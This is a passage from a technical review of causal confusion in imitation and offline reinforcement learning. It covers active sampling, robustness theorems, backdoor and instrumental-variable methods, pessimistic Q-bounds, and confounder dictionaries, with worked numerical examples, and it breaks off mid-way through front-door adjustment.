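Sometimes the recordings already contain the moments that a trial would produce, but too few of them to influence training much. *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Gupta, Rudner and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to sample such moments more often in offline reinforcement learning, which uses recorded actions and rewards instead of acting. The method trains several value estimators, which predict future reward, and favors moments where they disagree or make large prediction errors. It doesn't require anyone to name the nuisance variable in advance.

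In one test, an agent crossed a simulated junction behind other cars while a yellow tile flashed whenever the car in front had stopped. Obeying the tile was the right choice in 98% of the data. With ordinary sampling, the agent needed four times as many training steps to perform well as it did without the tile. Active sampling removed almost all of that delay. Another test used a maze where the goal was in the top-right corner in 6,000 recorded episodes and in a random place in 200. Active sampling halved the number of steps, but both methods ended at a similar reward.

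Those two results fit Spencer and colleagues' view that varied data and enough training can overcome a shortcut. A third test, on the racing game Enduro with the previous action shown on screen, fits it less well, because active sampling also raised the final reward by about 40%. Active sampling from 70% of the recordings did better than ordinary sampling from all of them. However, Gupta and colleagues chose Enduro after trying 20 Atari games, only a few of which showed any harm from displaying the previous action.

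Active sampling cannot help where positivity fails, because the data contain no examples of the missing combination to revisit. It may also waste samples on moments that are hard to predict because they are noisy. The experiments did not test for this.

### Acting is not enough by itself

Schulte and Poupart (2024) point out in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* that an agent learning by reinforcement in its environment has the two most powerful sources of evidence about causes, the order of events and the ability to act. But Lyle, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration*, found that these do not always prevent causal confusion. Agents that explore too little still learn spurious correlations, even when they use algorithms with formal guarantees on how much experience they need to become nearly optimal.

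An agent that quickly learns to drive well, for instance, brakes for pedestrians and rarely otherwise, so its experience comes to resemble the expert's recordings. To separate the lamp from the pedestrian, it would have to brake occasionally on an empty road, which looks like a mistake if the only aim is reward. Lyle and colleagues therefore designed an exploration strategy that deliberately tests causal hypotheses. It avoided causal confusion better than existing methods on a range of tasks.

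### Learning from someone else's experiments

If the data only need to contain interventions, a policy could learn from interventions that someone else carried out. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested this with behavioural cloning in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. In every episode, their expert faced a new causal graph over five variables, A to E. It first set each variable in turn and observed how the others responded. It was then given the goal of making one variable as large as possible, and used what it had found to choose the best intervention. A network learned to imitate recordings of the expert without acting during training.

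D never influenced E in the training graphs, even indirectly, but the strongest influence on E in the test graphs ran through D. The cloned agent still earned close to the highest possible reward, whereas a network that had only memorised which variables affect which would have failed. The agent's choices also matched the expert's better than they matched four simpler rules, two that used correlations and two that repeated or adapted whichever earlier action had seemed to work. To do this, the agent had to experiment at test time rather than only observe.

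Two variations made the task harder. In the first, a cue marked five of ten variables as relevant, and the agent experimented on the right five even for combinations absent from training. The second used images, and the agent had to work out whether colour, shape or texture determined the reward. It learned this much better when it also had to predict written explanations of each result. Explanations could resolve even a perfect confound. When the rewarded object stood out in colour, shape and texture at once, agents trained to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape, and the same held for colour and texture. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text, could apply the strategy to a new feature after four worked examples, provided that these included explanations or reasoning.

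This seems to conflict with the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe, in which an imitator takes its own actions as evidence of an expert's knowledge. But their expert knew where the prize was before the episode began, whereas Lampinen and colleagues' expert found everything out during the episode, so the record contained all the evidence behind its later choices.

Ordinary demonstrations seldom show an expert experimenting to find causes. A driver does not press the brake on an empty road to see what the brake lamp does, so a policy cloned from the driver does not learn to run such tests. Lampinen and colleagues do not claim that passive learning is as good as active learning or that confounding ceases to matter. Their experiments used small causal graphs, unlimited new episodes and a near-perfect expert.

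### Does robustness require a causal model?

All of these methods assume that a policy needs causal knowledge to cope with change. De Haan and colleagues proved a limited version of this claim. They showed that a model that correctly predicts the expert's response to every intervention on the inputs must correctly represent which inputs cause the expert's action. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves the much broader result that an agent that performs well under a sufficiently large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

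The changes considered here are local interventions, which replace a variable's value v with f(v) without looking at any other variable. Examples include setting a variable to a constant and shifting an object's position by a fixed distance. A mixture applies several such interventions, each with some probability. The agent's regret, δ, is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible. If δ is zero for every mixture, the agent's policies determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility. If δ is small, they determine an approximation whose errors grow in proportion to δ and which may omit weak causal links. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

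The proof recovers the model by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. An example from Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, shows how. An agent chooses 0 or 1 and earns a point if its choice equals A. We want to know whether another variable, B, influences A. When B is set to 0, A is 0 with probability 0.7, so the agent chooses 0. When A itself is set to 1, the agent chooses 1. Now apply the first intervention with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. The probability that A is 0 is then 0.7q, and the agent should switch when this equals one half:

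0.7q = 0.5, so q = 5/7

An observer who sees only the agent's choices can find the switch at q = 5/7 and calculate the probability 0.5/q = 0.7. In the same example, A is 1 with probability 0.9 when B is set to 1. Mixing that intervention with one that sets A to 0 puts the switch at q = 5/9, so the same calculation gives 0.9. The probability that A is 0 is therefore 0.7 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, so B must influence A.

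The result rests on strong premises:

- The agent's decision does not alter the parts of the environment that affect its utility. This fits a classifier but not a car.
- The best policy depends on the environment. Otherwise one fixed policy could succeed everywhere without any knowledge.
- The agent does well under all mixtures of local interventions on all the relevant variables, including any that it cannot observe.
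- The agent knows which change has occurred. An agent that copes without this knowledge also qualifies, so this premise costs little.
- The environment is not one of a negligible set of finely tuned exceptions, such as one in which a variable affects only the spread of an outcome and never its average.

The third premise matters most for someone training a policy. A policy that ignores the lamp will still work after the lamp is rewired, even if it has no model of what lights it. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer changes would require less causal knowledge, but still some. Their theorem concerns the information a policy contains, and does not require the network to store a causal graph or reason with one.

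The theorem also does not provide a training method. Richens and Everitt stress that rewarding an agent across many environments gives it an incentive to learn a causal model but does not ensure that it can. If the training data fit several causal graphs equally well, no algorithm can tell which is right without further assumptions, and the agent cannot be robust to every change. The theorem therefore limits what behavioural cloning can achieve at least as much as it encourages the use of causal methods.

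### Extensions and a test

Later work has relaxed some of the premises. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extended the theorem to agents whose actions change their environment, such as robots and cars. But the algorithm in their workshop paper needs a complete list of the variables, the utility function, the causal links immediately around the decision, and an agent that acts optimally under every mixture of interventions. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) drops the label identifying which change has occurred. The agent sees only its own history, so whatever it knows about the environment has to be in its memory.

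A related theorem replaces many environments with many goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent in one fixed, fully visible environment that can achieve any sequence of up to n subgoals with a success rate of at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They show how to extract from its choices the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

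√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 51, the error is at most about 0.11. An agent that pursues only immediate results need not contain such a model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random. These models predict the effects of the agent's own actions, but they need not predict what happens when something else changes the environment, which is the case that matters for shortcuts.

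None of these proofs shows that building a causal graph into a network improves it. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) tested this by training models with and without the correct causal graph to predict environments with several agents. When the models had the same data and could observe everything, the graph made no direct difference to their errors under new conditions. The graph helped when they could observe only part of the environment or when the layout changed. Interventions in the training data helped the models generalise to larger numbers of agents, but those results left out lidar, which measures distances with a laser. The paper concludes that learning robust causal representations is intractable in practice when low-level sensors are correlated and the number of interventions is limited.

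## What can be done when the confounder was never recorded?

The mask search can only hide inputs, so it cannot help if the driver saw the pedestrian through a side window, outside the camera's view. The pedestrian is then a hidden confounder. Back-door adjustment cannot help either, because it has to average over the confounder, which nobody recorded. Any remedy therefore has to use knowledge from outside the recorded data.

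### When copying is enough

Some hidden variables do no harm. Suppose a driver hears rain on the roof and slows down. The recordings have no sound, but they show whether the road is wet. The risk of a crash depends only on the car's speed and how wet the road is. An imitator that slows down on wet roads as often as the driver did will have the same crash rate, even though it never hears the rain.

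The pedestrian at the side window is different, because the pedestrian affects both whether the driver brakes and whether the car hits someone. Nothing in the policy's input separates these two effects. A policy that brakes at random 20% of the time, as often as the driver in the earlier example, fails to brake for 160 of the 200 pedestrians.

In 2020, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim turned this distinction into a test on the causal graph, the π-backdoor criterion. First delete the arrows that leave the action X. Then look for a set Z of variables that the imitator can see and that blocks every remaining path between X and the outcome Y. If there is such a set, a policy that copies P(x | z) produces the same distribution of outcomes as the expert, even if nobody recorded the outcomes. In the two examples, the remaining paths are:

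- speed ← rain → wet road → crash, which the wet road blocks
- braking ← pedestrian → crash, which no visible variable blocks

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) describes the criterion as complete, meaning that if no set passes, no algorithm can guarantee successful imitation from the graph and the demonstrations alone.

Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim extended the test in 2021 to tasks with many steps, as the sequential π-backdoor criterion. Each action X_t gets its own set Z_t. The criterion tests X_t in an altered graph where the imitator also chooses every later action, each using its own set, because the expert will no longer be there to correct anything. An action also passes if it has no causal path to the outcome in this graph.

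### A maze with a misleading compass

Tagor and colleagues tried the sequential criterion on simulated robots, in tasks that grew out of a benchmark from *CILBench*, by Tagor, Li and Bareinboim. In one task, a four-legged robot has up to 1,000 steps to walk through a maze while a hidden wind pushes it and affects its reward. The expert knows which way the robot faces, while the imitator instead gets a compass reading that mixes the robot's direction with the wind's.

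The compass is a collider. A policy that ignores it leaves this path blocked, and a policy that uses it opens the path:

turn ← robot's direction → compass ← wind → outcome

The criterion therefore excludes the compass. In the other task, a humanoid robot has 2,000 steps to cross a maze during earth tremors. A vibration sensor that responds to the tremors replaces the robot's own velocity. In both tasks, the disturbance behaves differently at test time than in the demonstrations.

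Tagor and colleagues trained four algorithms, each with and without the adjustment. Behavioural cloning used only the recordings, while GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn also trained policies in the simulator. SQIL uses reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for the expert's recorded steps and 0 for the policy's own. IQ-Learn learns a value function whose implied reward is consistent with the expert's behaviour. The table gives success rates in percent, first with the adjustment and then without it.

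| Task | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | SQIL | IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 87.6 | 77.9 / 0.0 | 74.1 / 0.0 | 90.7 / 0.0 | 84.3 / 0.0 |
| Ant, large maze | 55.9 | 39.8 / 0.0 | 7.3 / 0.0 | 45.0 / 0.0 | 58.9 / 0.0 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8 | 10.4 / 5.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 24.7 / 0.1 | 19.1 / 2.4 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0 | 8.0 / 5.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 8.0 / 0.0 | 3.0 / 0.0 |

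In the ant mazes, no algorithm reached the goal without the adjustment, but the adjustment did not stop errors from accumulating. In the large ant maze, the cloned policy followed the expert's path at first, then drifted off it and could not recover. The last row is based on only 100 runs per imitator, too few to distinguish 3% from 8%.

During training, when the disturbances matched those in the demonstrations, the versions of GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn that used the misleading sensor earned about as much reward as the others, and sometimes more. In-distribution testing would not have revealed the problem because the sensor was useful there.

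The method requires the whole causal graph in advance, including where the hidden variables act. Tagor and colleagues warn that one missing arrow from a confounder to an action can make the chosen sets invalid. In these mazes, the graph mainly served to exclude one sensor, the compass, and an engineer who knew that wind disturbs it could have removed it without the criterion. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a bad sensor can ruin a policy, but weaker evidence that the criterion would help someone who did not already know which sensor was bad.

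The formal guarantee does not cover the mazes either. The robot's hidden direction affects both the expert's movements and where the robot goes next, so the full condition for imitation is not met. Tagor and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the remaining variables carry enough information to approximate the expert.

Their own theoretical contribution concerns long tasks, where the sets Z_t would otherwise grow with every step. They assume that no causal link spans more than k steps and that the causal structure is the same at every step. They then need to solve the problem only for k + 1 steps and can apply the result along the whole trajectory. In the large ant maze, windows of 1 to 10 steps worked best, and most of the algorithms did much worse with 0 or 100. A hidden goal that persists through the whole episode would violate the first assumption.

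### Instrumental variables

If no set passes the criterion, exact imitation requires stronger assumptions. One option is to use an instrumental variable, or instrument, a source of variation in the policy's input that is unrelated to the confounder.

Suppose that a pilot corrects every displacement S of a drone by an equal amount, so the rule to learn is A = S. A gust U displaces the drone and also adds to the action that reaches the motors. Neither the pilot nor the learner can measure the gust. If W is the drone's position before the gust, then

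S = W + U

A = S + U

Let W and U be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Since A = W + 2U, ordinary regression of A on S gives a slope of

cov(S, A) / var(S) = (1 + 2) / (1 + 1) = 1.5

The regression attributes part of the gust's effect on the action to the displacement. More data would only make the estimate of 1.5 more precise. This wrong slope also has a lower mean squared error on held-out data, at 0.5 compared with 1 for the pilot's true slope. But a drone that flies with a slope of 1.5 overcorrects, because the next gust will again add its own effect to the action.

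The earlier position W can serve as an instrument. It varies independently of the gust, so any change in the action that accompanies a change in W must have come through the displacement:

cov(W, A) / cov(W, S) = 1 / 1 = 1

The same idea works for rules that are not straight lines. The policy f has to satisfy a moment condition,

E[A − f(S) | W] = 0

which means that its errors average zero at every value of the instrument. For f(S) = bS, the left side is (1 − b)W, which is zero for every W only if b = 1.

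An instrument must meet three conditions:

- It is related to the policy's input S.
- It is independent of the confounder U.
- It affects the action only through S.

Data can confirm the first condition. The other two involve an unrecorded variable, so justifying them depends mainly on knowing how the data arose.

### Old states as instruments

In a recorded trajectory, the obvious candidates for an instrument are earlier states. Swamy, Choudhury, Bagnell and Wu took this approach in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (2022). They considered noise that affects two successive actions:

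a_t = π(s_t) + u_t + u_{t−1}

The term u_{t−1} also affected the previous action, which helped produce the current state, so the state and the noise are correlated. The previous state, s_{t−1}, came before both noise terms, so it can serve as the instrument.

Their paper gives two ways to use it. DoubIL first clones a biased policy and runs it in a simulator from the earlier state. This produces a new current state whose noise is unrelated to the noise in the recorded action. The final policy learns to predict the recorded action from the simulated state. ResiduIL needs no simulator and instead trains the policy π against a second network, f, which sees only the instrument z:

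min over π, max over f: E[2(a − π(s)) f(z) − f(z)²]

For a fixed policy, the best f(z) is the policy's average error at z, and the objective then equals the average of f(z)². In the drone example, a slope of 1.5 leaves an average error of −0.5W, so the objective is 0.25. With a slope of 1, the only remaining error is the gust, which W cannot predict, so the objective is zero.

Shao and colleagues extended the approach to their two kinds of hidden variable, information that only the expert has and noise that neither side sees. Their algorithm, DML-IL, uses the whole history up to k steps ago, h_{t−k}, as the instrument. The policy itself sees the full history h_t, from which it can partly infer what the expert knew. The moment condition becomes

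E[a_t − π(h_t) | h_{t−k}] = 0

DML-IL first trains a network to generate the most recent k steps from the older history. It then trains the policy on these generated steps instead of the recorded ones, to break the link between the recorded states and the noise in the recorded action.

History is a valid instrument only under four conditions. The current noise must be independent of the noise k steps ago, and older events must influence the expert's action only through the current state and the hidden variables. Older history must still help predict recent history. Finally, the noise must add to the expert's action, because otherwise it does not average out. Shao and colleagues consider this last assumption reasonable for wind acting on a drone but not for much of healthcare.

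The second condition is harder to meet when a human demonstrator follows a plan. The plan influences both the earlier states and the current action, so an earlier state is no longer a valid instrument for a policy that sees only the current state. Shao and colleagues' framework can treat the plan as something the expert knows, but the policy then has to infer the plan from the history.

Under their assumptions, Shao and colleagues prove that over T steps the policy's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

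T²(cεν + 2δ)

Here ε is the remaining error in the moment condition, and ν is larger when the instrument is weaker. The constant c depends on the distribution of the noise, and δ measures how much of the expert's private information cannot be inferred from the history. The bound still grows with T², as it does for ordinary cloning, so removing the confounding does not stop errors from accumulating.

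### How far back to look

Choosing k involves a trade-off because a recent state may share noise with the current action, while an old one predicts the current state poorly. Any k larger than necessary is valid, but Shao and colleagues prove that ν never falls as k increases.

They tested how much choosing too small a k hurts performance in tasks where the noise lasted 10 steps. A score of 1 matches an expert without noise, and 0 matches random actions.

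| Assumed k | HalfCheetah | Ticket pricing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The HalfCheetah policy tolerated a moderate mistake in k, then lost half its score between k = 6 and k = 5. An engineer with only the recordings would not know which side of that drop a chosen k was on.

In *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025) propose a way to choose the instrument from the data. For each candidate past state, they fit a rule whose errors average zero given that state. They then test whether the errors are fully independent of the state. This is a stronger requirement, because the errors can average zero at every value of the state while their spread still depends on it. If the candidate is valid, the errors are independent of it.

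The converse needs more assumptions, as the drone example shows. Suppose the candidate is V = W + U/2, which is invalid because it contains part of the gust. Using it as an instrument gives a slope of 4/3 instead of 1 and leaves an error of −W/3 + 2U/3, which is uncorrelated with V. If W and U are normally distributed, V and the error are also independent, so the invalid instrument passes the test. If either W or U is not normally distributed, V and the error are dependent, and the test will detect this with a large enough sample.

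Zeng and colleagues prove that the test cannot work in linear systems where all the noise is normally distributed, but does work in linear systems with suitable non-normal noise. For nonlinear systems, their proof needs another condition on the unknown distributions. The procedure also accepts the first past state for which the test finds no dependence, but with little data the test may be too weak to detect dependence that exists.

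In three simulated control tasks, the method eventually chose the right state more than 80% of the time for every noise distribution tested. Its policies also came closer to the expert than those from cloning, DoubIL or ResiduIL. DoubIL and ResiduIL assumed that noise affected only two successive actions, but it lasted longer in these tasks.

The test tasks in this line of work are still artificial. Shao and colleagues added noise to the action that becomes exactly independent after k steps, as their theory requires. In their three robot tasks, the expert also knew a changing target speed that was missing from the data. They rescaled the robot's recorded position by that speed so that the policy could infer the speed from the history. The experiments show that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but not how often real demonstrations meet those assumptions.

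### Inferring the hidden variable while acting

If a hidden fact stays the same throughout an episode, a policy may be able to discover it by acting. In *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2024), Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues train a network to infer the expert's hidden information and a policy that takes the inferred value as extra input. In Ortega and colleagues' slot-machine example, the hidden fact would be which arm pays best. The network has to infer the best arm from wins and losses, without counting the policy's choice of arm as evidence.

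Shao and colleagues note that this kind of method needs access to the expert or a simulator during training, and that the 2022 version of Vuorio and colleagues' paper gives no bound on the gap to the expert. The approach also depends on the policy's experience revealing the hidden fact before a mistake does serious harm. This is feasible for a gambler who loses a few pulls on a slot machine, but not for a car that would have to hit a pedestrian to learn that it should have braked.

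### Using noisy measurements

Sometimes the data contain an imperfect measurement of the hidden variable. For instance, a doctor may act on how ill a patient is, while the records contain only an error-prone lab test. A cloned policy that takes the test result as input may work at the original hospital but can fail at another that uses a different device. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) uses the measurement during training but leaves it out of the final policy's input.

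Their target is the action the expert would take most often if someone set the visible state to s and the hidden variable kept its overall frequencies. This is the back-door formula, except that the variable to average over is hidden. To calculate it, they use the measurement and the previous visible state as imperfect indicators of the hidden variable.

Suppose that a doctor treats severely ill patients and no others. Severe illness affects 30% of all patients, and the lab test is positive for 80% of them and 20% of the rest. The learner knows none of these figures. Among patients who now have one particular set of vital signs, it sees the following:

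| Previous vital signs | Treated | Positive test |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 90% | 74% |
| Good | 50% | 50% |

The method looks for two numbers, p for a positive test and n for a negative one, whose average matches the share of patients treated in each row:

0.74p + 0.26n = 0.90

0.50p + 0.50n = 0.50

The solution is p = 4/3 and n = −1/3. Of all patients, 38% test positive, so the estimated probability of treatment is 0.38 × 4/3 − 0.62 × 1/3 = 0.30. This is the correct causal answer, since 30% of patients would still be severely ill if their vital signs were set from outside.

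As a treatment policy, however, the result is alarming because the most common action is now "do not treat", although between half and nine-tenths of the patients with these vital signs needed treatment. The vital signs are partly a symptom of the illness, and the intervention deliberately discards what they reveal about it. Bo and Ghassami prove that choosing the most likely action, as cloning does, gives the lowest expected error when conditions stay the same. Their target can do better only if the relationship between the illness and the visible data changes. A change in the lab test's errors does not affect the target, provided the overall frequency of severe illness stays the same.

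The data cannot confirm that the test's errors are unrelated to the vital signs once severity is known, or that the two indicators distinguish every relevant level of severity.

Bo and Ghassami's most realistic experiment used hourly vital signs from real intensive-care patients. The dataset did not include treatments, so they simulated the doctor's decisions with a rule based on the vital signs and the previous level of lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation. They gave the learner only a noisy version of the lactate level. Their method matched the simulated decisions better than cloning did when the mix of patients or the measurement error changed. The comparison measured agreement with the rule, not whether patients would have done better.

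### Assuming the worst about unseen outcomes

Hidden confounders also mislead reinforcement learning from recorded actions and rewards. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example from Pong. The demonstrator sees the whole screen and hits the ball towards the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner. A learner that cannot see the opponent finds that centre shots nearly always score, so it overrates them.

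Without further assumptions, the recordings cannot reveal the true value of a centre shot, but they do limit how low it can be. Let Q(s, x) be the best total reward obtainable after taking action x in state s. When the demonstrator chose x, the data show what followed. When the demonstrator chose something else, nobody knows what x would have done, so the method assumes the lowest possible reward, a, and the worst possible next state:

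Q(s, x) ≥ P(x | s) · [average recorded reward + γ · average value of the next state] + (1 − P(x | s)) · [a + γ · value of the worst state]

The factor γ discounts later rewards, and all the values on the right are lower bounds. Choosing the action with the highest bound gives a policy whose true return is at least that bound.

Suppose a single shot earns 1 if it scores and 0 otherwise. In a given state, the demonstrator aims at the centre 20% of the time and scores on 90% of those shots, and aims at a corner 80% of the time and scores on 60% of those.

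| Shot | Recorded success | Lowest possible value | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.90 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.18 + 0.8 = 0.98 |
| Corner | 0.60 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.48 + 0.2 = 0.68 |

A standard learner would choose the centre, and the cautious one would choose the corner. The ranges overlap, so the data do not show which shot is better. The guarantee can also be nearly useless, because an action the demonstrator rarely took has a low bound no matter how good it is.

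Li and colleagues built this bound into the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard algorithm that uses a neural network to estimate Q. Each recorded step updates the values of all the actions, using the usual target for the action taken and the pessimistic target for the rest. The network only approximates the bound, and the algorithm estimates the worst state from random samples, so the proof does not strictly cover the trained policy. The proof also assumes that the hidden variables are drawn independently at every step, but the opponent's position in Pong carries over from one frame to the next.

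They tested the algorithm on 12 Atari games with part of the screen masked. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, it averaged 1.04 after a million steps and beat the demonstrator in seven games. An ordinary DQN trained on the same kind of demonstrations averaged 0.10, and another that learned by playing the masked games itself averaged 0.13. This second DQN usually began to improve only after about three million steps, so part of its gap with the algorithm reflects the short training time.

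The masks also made the problem easier than many real ones. Li and colleagues hid regions the demonstrator looked at, but a player could do well without seeing them. In Pong, for example, the opponent follows a fixed strategy, and returning the ball is enough to have a chance of scoring. In contrast, a car has to detect pedestrians to stop for them, and a pessimistic bound would not change that.

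It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from handling the confounder. The bound favours actions that the demonstrator took often, so the algorithm partly imitates the demonstrator, who is a very good player. In the example above, a policy that copied the demonstrator's most common shot would also choose the corner. Li and colleagues compared their algorithm only with other versions of DQN. Comparing it with behavioural cloning on the same masked screens would help show how much of the improvement comes from imitation.

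## How does training with a confounder dictionary work, and does it perform the adjustment it claims?

When nobody recorded the confounder, another option is to average over a confounder dictionary, a stored table of vectors that substitutes for it. The method needs no new data, simulator or expert. Researchers have added it to systems that describe images, answer questions about images and navigate buildings, and these systems often score higher with a dictionary. However, the calculation is not back-door adjustment, so adjustment can't explain the higher scores.

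### From user preferences to object classes

An early version comes from visual dialog, a task in which a model sees an image and a conversation about it and ranks 100 candidate answers to the next question. In *Two Causal Principles for Improving Visual Dialog*, Qi, Niu and colleagues (2019) argued that the preferences of the people who produced the data are a hidden confounder. After a conversation about a man, for example, people may favour answers that contain "he", and this preference affects both the questions and the answers. Since nobody recorded the preferences, Qi and colleagues represented them with a table of 100 vectors, which started as the features of the 100 most popular answers and was updated during training.

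In their causal graph, the conversation so far influences the preference u. Setting the conversation from outside does not cut that arrow, so the weights may depend on it:

P(answer | do(question, history, image)) = Σ_u P(answer | question, history, image, u) · P(u | history)

The network computes the weights P(u | history) by attention, which compares a query vector with every entry in a table and turns the similarities into weights that add up to one. These weights change with the input, which this graph allows but the graphs behind most later dictionaries do not.

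The dictionary added little. On a ranking score out of 100, the basic model got 57.21. Training it on human ratings of the candidate answers raised this to 72.36, and adding the dictionary raised it to 72.65. The ratings therefore account for 15.15 of the 15.44 points gained. Qi and colleagues derive this use of the ratings from the same causal formula, but the score measures agreement with human ratings, so training on them would help whether or not the causal interpretation is correct.

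The causal graph has no direct arrow from the conversation to the answer, because the annotators were not allowed to copy from earlier answers. Removing that direct input, which needed no dictionary, raised the basic model's score from 57.21 to 61.88.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Visual Commonsense R-CNN*, turned the dictionary into a general recipe. Their system, VC R-CNN, learns features for an object X by predicting which other objects Y appear near it. Keyboards and mice usually appear on tables, so a network that learns from co-occurrence may link them to the table instead of the computer. The recipe has four steps:

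1. **Choose the confounder classes.** VC R-CNN uses the 80 object classes of MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs.
2. **Average their features.** A pretrained detector turns every example of a class into a vector, and the mean of these vectors becomes that class's entry.
3. **Weight the entries.** Each entry counts in proportion to its class's frequency, P(z). VC R-CNN also multiplies each entry by an attention weight, which it computes from the image region that contains Y.
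4. **Move the average inside the softmax**, the last step of the network, which turns raw scores into probabilities.

A toaster and a refrigerator appear together because of the kitchen, which is not recorded. The objects are visible signs of the kitchen, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that the objects themselves are the confounders.

### Moving the average inside the softmax

The back-door formula requires a separate prediction for every value of z, followed by an average of the predictions. With 80 entries, that means 80 predictions for every training example. The normalised weighted geometric mean (NWGM) approximation averages the raw scores, called logits, and applies the softmax once:

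Σ_z P(z) · softmax(f(x, z)) ≈ softmax(Σ_z P(z) · f(x, z))

The name describes the derivation, which replaces the ordinary average of the probabilities with a geometric mean. This raises each probability to the power P(z), multiplies the results, and rescales the products to add up to one. Softmax probabilities are proportional to exponentials of the logits, so multiplying them adds the logits, and the result is exactly the right-hand side. The only error comes from using a geometric mean instead of an ordinary one.

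That error can be large. For example, if a yes-or-no prediction has a logit of 1 and the confounder adds or subtracts 2 with equal chance, the logits are 3 and −1. These correspond to probabilities of 0.95 and 0.27, which average 0.61. Averaging the logits first gives 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73. If the confounder shifts the logit by only 0.2 either way, both methods give 0.73. In this example, the approximation becomes less accurate as the confounder's effect grows.

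A further problem arises because these systems usually make the logit a sum of two parts, f(x, z) = f_x(x) + f_z(z). The average is then

f_x(x) + Σ_z P(z) · f_z(z)

The second term does not contain x, so it adds the same vector to every input, as the bias term in an ordinary network layer already does. Wang, He and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Causality-based Cross-Modal Representation Learning for Vision-and-Language Navigation* that the term is constant and affects all inputs equally in the frequency-weighted version of their system, CausalVLN.

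VC R-CNN avoids a constant by including Y's image region in the function it averages. Most later systems avoid it by replacing P(z) with attention weights that depend on the input x. But these weights play the role of P(z | x), the term that back-door adjustment is supposed to remove. Given a picture of a kitchen, attention can put most of its weight on the kitchen entry, just as the observational formula would.

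### Why training leads back to the correlation

Suppose a dictionary for the brake lamp example contains the true confounder, with one entry for "pedestrian" (weight 0.2) and one for "no pedestrian" (weight 0.8). Let the entries contribute +3 and −3 to the logit for braking, so that their weighted average is −1.8.

The network now learns to predict the driver's actions from the lamp. In the recordings, the driver braked in 82% of the moments when the lamp was lit and 3% of the moments when it was off, which correspond to logits of 1.50 and −3.64. Training can match these exactly by setting f_x to 3.30 for a lit lamp and −1.84 for an unlit one, because the dictionary subtracts 1.8 from each. The network then predicts 0.82 and 0.03, the same as with no dictionary. The correct interventional answer is 0.20 in both cases.

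Back-door adjustment first fits P(y | x, z) using each example's own z, then averages the fitted predictions over P(z). Training with a confounder dictionary merges these steps. The network does not receive each example's z, and the loss compares the averaged output with the recorded answer. The loss is therefore lowest when the output equals P(y | x), the observational probability. This remains true if the weights come from attention or if an exact average replaces NWGM, and more data of the same kind only brings a flexible network closer to P(y | x).

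A dictionary can still affect what a network learns from limited data, as many added components can. The causal formula does not guarantee that the dictionary will help, and only experiments can show whether it does.

### GOAT

*Vision-and-Language Navigation via Causal Learning* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) presents GOAT, a navigation agent that makes the most elaborate use of dictionaries in a learned policy. The agent receives a written instruction, such as "Exit the office and turn right into the kitchen", and 36 images that show its surroundings in all directions. At each step it moves to a neighbouring point or stops, and it succeeds if it stops within three metres of the goal. On the Room-to-Room benchmark (R2R), the training instructions cover 61 buildings, and the main test of new versions uses 2,349 instructions in 11 other buildings.

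GOAT has a back-door module for confounders that its designers could name and a front-door module for those that they could not. The back-door module uses two dictionaries:

- **Keywords.** A program picks out 74 direction and landmark words, such as "right" and "kitchen". The language model RoBERTa turns each occurrence into a vector, and the average over all sentences becomes the word's entry.
- **Rooms.** BLIP, a model that answers questions about images, names the room in each training image. CLIP, an image model, supplies the features, which the researchers average for each of 50 room types.

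The best version weights the rooms by frequency and the keywords by attention. It adds the averages to the agent's internal features early in the network instead of to the final logits. Adding them early makes NWGM unnecessary, but the result is no longer an average of predictions, because the later layers are nonlinear. GOAT relies on the assumption that unbiased features lead to unbiased predictions.

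### Front-door adjustment

The front-door module is for influences that are hard to list, such as decorating style, sentence patterns and the typical shape of a route. Front-door adjustment can calculate the effect of X on Y without any record of the confounder, provided that a recorded mediator M lies between them. Three conditions must hold:

- X affects Y only through M.
- X and M have no hidden common cause.
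- Every back-door path from M to Y goes through X, so holding X fixed blocks it.

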